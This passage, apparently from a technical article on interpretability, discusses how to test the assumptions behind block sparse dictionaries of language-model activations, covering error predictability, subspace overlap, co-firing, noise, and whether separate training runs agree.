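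But the error is partly predictable from the activation. According to Shi and colleagues, a linear map from the activation predicts between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, averaged over coordinates, and a similar map predicts 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared length. Some of the error comes from fitting, for example because an L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients, and better training could remove it. The rest may contain features missing from the dictionary. These would not necessarily prevent recovery of the blocks the dictionary contains, but they could make the encoder select the wrong blocks.

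### Measurements on a trained dictionary

An analyst can test most of these assumptions on a trained block dictionary without knowing the true features:

- **Overlap.** Make each block orthonormal and compute the singular values of D_gᵀD_h for blocks that are active together. These are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix for all active blocks together shows how much a joint least-squares fit would magnify noise. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses the average squared cosine between atoms and the Welch bounds on how small it can be. For blocks, the trace bound gives the corresponding minimum.
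- **Spread of strengths.** Divide the weakest active contribution in each activation by the strongest. If the ratio is often below (2s − 1)μ, the selection guarantee for one-pass encoders often fails.
- **Co-firing.** For each pair of blocks, measure how often each is active without the other, as Peng and colleagues' main recovery theorem requires. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) also uses the number of pairs that ever fire together, and the stable rank of the co-activation matrix, which is low when groups of atoms behave alike.
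- **Filling of the subspace.** Plot the coordinates inside a block after swapping the relevant word and subtracting the average, as Gupta and colleagues did.
- **Number and size of blocks.** Train again with different values of G and b, and check which subspaces remain.
- **Noise.** Refit the active blocks by least squares, then try to predict the remaining error from the activation. If a simple map can predict it, it is not independent noise.

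Agreement between training runs tests several assumptions at once. Blocks should be compared using the projection matrices P and P′ of matched subspaces. If the subspaces are identical, trace(PP′)/b is 1. For a random pair it averages b/d, which is 0.008 in the GPT-2 example. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which the atoms that changed between runs lay mostly in low-dimensional subspaces that reappeared across runs.

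In synthetic tests by Choi and colleagues, agreement between runs had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary, but agreement can also be misleading. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on synthetic data with 100 atoms in 80 dimensions. Ordinary autoencoders matched each other with an average cosine of 0.57, but matched the true dictionary at 0.48. A design that learns its atoms in a fixed order matched the true dictionary at 0.81, although its runs matched each other at 0.66.

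The runs also need independent starting points. Shi and colleagues describe one design that seemed stable because every run started with the same dictionary. Agreement between runs is also more useful when measured separately for each block, because an average over all blocks can hide large differences. On Gemma 2 2B, runs of Wang and colleagues' ordered design agreed well on the leading atoms but less well on later ones.
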